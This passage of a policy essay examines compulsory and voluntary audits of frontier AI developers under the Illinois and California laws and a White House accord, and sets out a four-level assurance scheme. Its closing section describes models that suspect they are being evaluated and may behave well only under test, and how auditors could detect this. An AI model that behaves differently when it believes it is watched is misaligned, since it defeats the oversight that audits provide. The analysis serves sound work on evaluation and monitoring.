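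A bonus like Gujarat's could do harm if auditors were judging whether a company had assessed its risks adequately. FTI and EY approached that question very differently under the DSA. If each had earned more for agreeing with the other, each would have had a reason to guess the other's conclusion. A strict auditor among lenient ones would earn less, even if it was right.

It may be impossible to take a second reading for rare disasters, or for good applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. An alternative is to test auditors with a known fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by David Rahman (2012), in which a monitor's employer sometimes secretly changes the thing being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A public body could prepare a copy of a lending model that wrongly refuses applicants from one district, or remove a safeguard from a test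 version of a chatbot, and include it in an ordinary audit. An auditor who reported no problem would fail, even if the paperwork was in order. The developer would have to cooperate without warning the auditor, and the method would test only for faults that somebody had thought to plant.

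## Annual audits of frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety laws for these companies but did not require audits. The Illinois audits start in 2028. They cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while other laws deal with everyday unfairness. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

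### From invited testers to required audits

Before this law, outsiders in the United States could examine an unreleased model only if its developer let them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and announced others with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, but the agreements are voluntary.

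The criteria can also be secret. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House would share its framework for vetting new models only with a select group of companies. A developer could truthfully announce that its model had been through this review, but its customers would not know what the reviewers had looked for.

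California legislators have repeatedly considered requiring audits and then dropped the requirement. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several examples, including an early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law that would have required annual audits. Legislators also removed similar requirements from bills on health care algorithms and companion chatbots.

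Anthropic became more supportive of compulsory audits over time. In 2024 it wanted companies, governments and academics to try out third-party testing before anyone set the standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, based on aviation safety, and for the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill. The largest developers evidently find its audits acceptable, either because the audits are well designed or because they will be easy to pass.

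### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, so a company can't avoid the audit by splitting its training into stages. However, the Act could miss a company that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power, and it would exempt a start-up with an extremely capable model but few customers.

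From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
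- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A hiring model that rejected thousands of qualified women would not meet this definition, so the auditor has no duty to look for one.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework duty or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some other duties, including whistleblower protection, start a year earlier.

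The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, avoid making misleading statements about its risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The requirement to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. This seems an odd omission, because the auditor, unlike the public, can read the internal records that would reveal an unreported incident.

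The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must also describe the methods and the kind of information used, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report. The requirement to describe methods is an improvement on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where readers often couldn't tell how an auditor had tested compliance with a duty.

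However, the law doesn't specify how much assurance the audit must give. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any. One auditor could use the accountants' standard for reasonable assurance and another a looser one, as happened with the two firms that audited X.

### Access, redactions and fines

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may impose security rules, such as a ban on copying, limits on note-taking or a requirement to read documents on its premises. The law doesn't mention access to staff or to the models. An auditor who wants to run new tests may have to argue that they are reasonably necessary to check compliance with a framework that consists mostly of procedures.

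Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can redact their copy too, so they may struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a security measure or hides an embarrassing finding. Illinois already trusts the same officials with confidential reports of safety incidents, and could have let them see complete audit reports.

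A developer that skips the audit, misses a required publication or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for one with revenue of $10 billion it is 0.01%. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue. Illinois will probably have to rely on bad publicity, which makes the redactions more important.

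The state will at least know which developers to expect audits from. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, and the emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a missing name would be easy to notice.

### California will register auditors

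On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors. Neither requires an AI company to hire one.

The first is SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest, and must decide when to suspend or remove an IVO. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

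The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit after that date without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and members of the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law's ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit.

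Companies have a modest legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit under the new criteria as evidence, though not as proof that the company was careful. Earlier drafts of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went much further. Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. This would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but an almost equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. The weaker version is probably wiser until California knows which auditors are reliable.

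Legislators also removed a plan for a state commission that would have written two levels of safety standards. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency will convene working groups to identify standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But if the agency approves two IVOs with different methods, good results from the two won't mean the same thing.

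The timing is also awkward. Illinois's first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before the registry has to open. Virginia is further behind. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, which supports these laws, reports that a Virginia commission is still studying how to license AI auditors.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

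The most practical objection is that there are too few competent auditors. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to have certified expertise and to face legal consequences for negligence.

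The Chamber also objected to the proposed California commission, arguing that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting "best practices" in different states, and pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

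Supporters reply that the lack of auditors is a reason to act. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed the California bills, argued that nobody has reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap becomes harder to defend as the systems improve. A legal requirement would create demand for auditors, and few people will train for the profession without that demand. Supporters can also point to public opinion. The California State Senate press release on SB 813 cites figures showing that nearly six in ten Americans lack confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that two-thirds have little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate it.

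The lawmakers accepted some of the criticism. California dropped the commission. After hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, Illinois clarified auditor qualifications and protections for company secrets, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The delay gives audit firms about eighteen months to prepare, which is enough time to hire people but not to agree on what makes a good audit.

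The complaint about conflicting state laws is weaker for frontier developers than for other AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires audits at least as strict. Congress hasn't passed such a law, but in June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft under which licensed IVOs would check large developers twice a year.

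Critics and supporters mostly assume that private firms will do the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions this in its analysis of a proposed national framework. It argues that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than an industry built from scratch. This is a serious alternative because tax-funded inspectors wouldn't depend on developers for their income. But they would need enough staff to keep up with every release, and the analysis notes that the proposed framework would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for a private audit profession, warns against relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed.

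The United Kingdom has chosen to develop the AI auditing profession before requiring audits. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance in general, from bias tests to safety checks. The government planned to bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This plan addresses the business groups' complaint about standards more directly than the Illinois law does. But companies can still refuse an audit, and those with the most to hide seem especially likely to do so.

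### The White House accord

The federal government has also preferred voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers:

- controls on frontier models
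- internal monitoring
- independent audits
- oversight by the board.

The arrangement resembles the three lines model that large companies already use, with outside auditors added. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes it as voluntary. The commitments are only "morally binding", so a company can break them without paying a fine.

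Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The first audits could therefore begin a year before those in Illinois. However, the companies will hire the auditors before agreeing on the control standards.

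The accord doesn't define who counts as independent. A developer could hire the consultancy that designed its controls, or an organisation that depends on it for research funding, and still claim to have kept its commitment. Desai calls the question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole". The criticism is correct, though Desai's firm would gain from a strict definition. As an easy first step, the six companies could adopt Illinois's rule against financial interests between auditor and developer without waiting for Congress.

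### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a more demanding audit. Auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm, a much broader range than Illinois's list of catastrophes. They would also examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm while only employees are using it.

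The comparison with accounting is fairly close. Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. Like a company's accounts, it is management's own statement, and outsiders want someone to check it. (Illinois lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report.) A developer's safeguards correspond to internal controls. If a developer has a filter to block requests for help with making a virus more dangerous, an auditor would test both the filter's design and its operation, for example by checking that nobody switched it off to make the model faster.

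Accountants offer reasonable or limited assurance. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. As the level rises, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company:

| Level | What the auditor can rely on and conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
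| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers more systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The auditor gets the access that the audit's scope and level require, which can include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computers, board papers and interviews with staff. Publishing the level with the result would prevent a common misunderstanding. A customer who reads "independently audited" may think the auditor checked whether the company was lying, but at AAL-1 the auditor mostly assumes the company is honest.

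### "We tested this model before release"

This claim is too vague to audit, because a developer that typed in ten questions an hour before the launch could make it honestly. A better version might be:

*Between 3 and 21 March, the safety team ran 5,000 listed prompts on the exact version released on 2 April, and the head of safety read the results before approving the release.*

An AAL-1 auditor might read the test report, check that it covers all 5,000 prompts, and repeat a few hundred of them on the released model. If the answers look similar, the claim is plausible. But the auditor has taken the company's word for the dates and which version the company tested.

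At AAL-2, the auditor could look at the original logs, interview the testers without their managers present and read the minutes of the release decision. The auditor could also compare the hashes of the tested and released models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. If the hashes match, the models are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the company altered the model after testing it and should be able to explain how.

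An AAL-3 auditor might ask what the company left out. The team may have run the prompts three times and reported only the best results. To rule this out, the auditor would need a complete record of the company's computer use in March and a way to match every large job to its purpose. This is hard even with full cooperation, because a big developer runs an enormous number of jobs.

At AAL-4, the auditor has to consider that the company may have forged the logs. The auditor would need evidence the company couldn't alter, such as records that the computer chips sign and store. Researchers would have to make such a system secure and practical before an auditor could rely on it for a frontier developer.

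Even a perfect AAL-4 audit of this claim would prove only that the company ran its tests. To show that the 5,000 prompts were well chosen or that the model did well, the auditor also has to judge the tests. A developer might sensibly pay for an AAL-2 audit that includes this judgement before paying for stronger proof that the tests were run.

### Frameworks that developers write themselves

Illinois specifies the ten subjects a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer, so its auditors will face the same difficulty as AstraZeneca's. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by more than ten percentage points, and another promises to "carefully consider" such results. If both release models that raise the chance by twelve points, the first has broken its framework and risks a fine of up to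 $1 million, while the second can receive a clean audit, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer the vaguer promise.

The law limits this problem by requiring developers to publish their frameworks. Anyone can compare the two promises, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies that already have strict frameworks would attract criticism if they replaced specific numbers with vague wording. But several developers have weakened their safety pledges despite bad publicity, so publication alone may not be enough.

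The better remedy is to let auditors criticise the framework. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have IVOs assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. Anthropic's proposal, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, would have an evaluator publish a review of the developer's risk report, judging its rigour and redactions and stating any disagreement with the overall level of risk. This would give readers a second opinion on the danger, which a finding of "substantially complied" does not. Two evaluators could well disagree, but the level of risk is so uncertain that readers would benefit from knowing about the disagreement.

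In *Assessing AI* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, sorts assessments by how broad their questions are and how independent the assessor is, and argues that both should suit the assessment's purpose. A compliance audit is narrow. It can establish that a developer ran the tests it planned, but finding a danger that nobody had planned for takes an open-ended search by someone free to choose where to look. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent but does not require such a search.

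### Trade secrets and scarce experts

Developers have good reasons to protect some information. A stolen copy of a frontier model would be extremely valuable, and a detailed description of how to get past its safeguards would help criminals. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would need a way to check the summaries.

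Confidentiality becomes a problem when it covers the auditor's opinions. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators couldn't reveal secrets such as a model's design, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Illinois lets the developer set confidentiality requirements and redact the published report, and doesn't guarantee auditors a comparable right to speak freely. An auditor in Illinois should negotiate that right before signing the contract, while it can still refuse the job.

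Secrecy also makes the shortage of experts worse. An auditor needs to understand how developers train and test models, and the people who know this best tend to work for developers or to have recently left them. The proposal recommends waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would temporarily exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates. It also suggests that audit organisations form consortia, so that a specialist in biological weapons and an expert in corporate governance don't have to work for the same firm. Illinois's wording allows this, because an auditor can show competence through experience of contracting with technical experts.

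### Models that change between audits

Like the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, auditors in Illinois will return only once a year, and a developer may release several models between audits. The developer must publish its own summary of risks with each model, but no outsider has to check the summary when the model is released.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes attaching conditions to each conclusion and automatically withdrawing the conclusion when a condition no longer holds. For example, a conclusion about the virus filter might be valid only while the developer uses the same filter on the same model. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, at regular intervals, and would carry out an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's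 responses and configuration for changes.

This would work better than a fixed yearly visit, but it would cost more. The auditor would also need permanent access to a developer's systems, which gives attackers another way in. A reasonable compromise for Illinois would be to keep the yearly audit and require a short check whenever a developer releases a model that crosses one of the risk thresholds in its own framework.

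### Models that suspect a test

An auditor who tests a model also has to consider whether it behaves differently during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases one pre-release model considered that it might be in an evaluation.

Suspicion doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves safely in all 1,000 of an auditor's test cases and shows signs of suspecting a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference, the model probably misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 cases are informative. A model that misbehaved in 7% of cases when it had no suspicion would still get through all 40 about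 5% of the time:

0.93^40 ≈ 0.055.

Even after 1,000 tests, the auditor could then rule out only failure rates above roughly 7%. More of the same tests would help slowly, because 24 of every 25 would add no new information.

Auditors could make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real requests. They could also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected a test, if the developer grants access. Either method may fail on a model that is better than its testers at detecting small inconsistencies.

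An auditor could also draw 300 past tasks at random from the logs of ordinary use. The model did that work before anyone had selected it for checking, so it had far less reason to suspect a test, although it still might have. If the auditor finds no misbehaviour in the 300 tasks, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided that the logs are complete and the auditor can recognise misbehaviour. Developers would have to protect their customers' privacy, so it would be easiest to start with the work that models do for the developer's own staff. Illinois already requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, and an auditor could reasonably ask for the logs of that use first.
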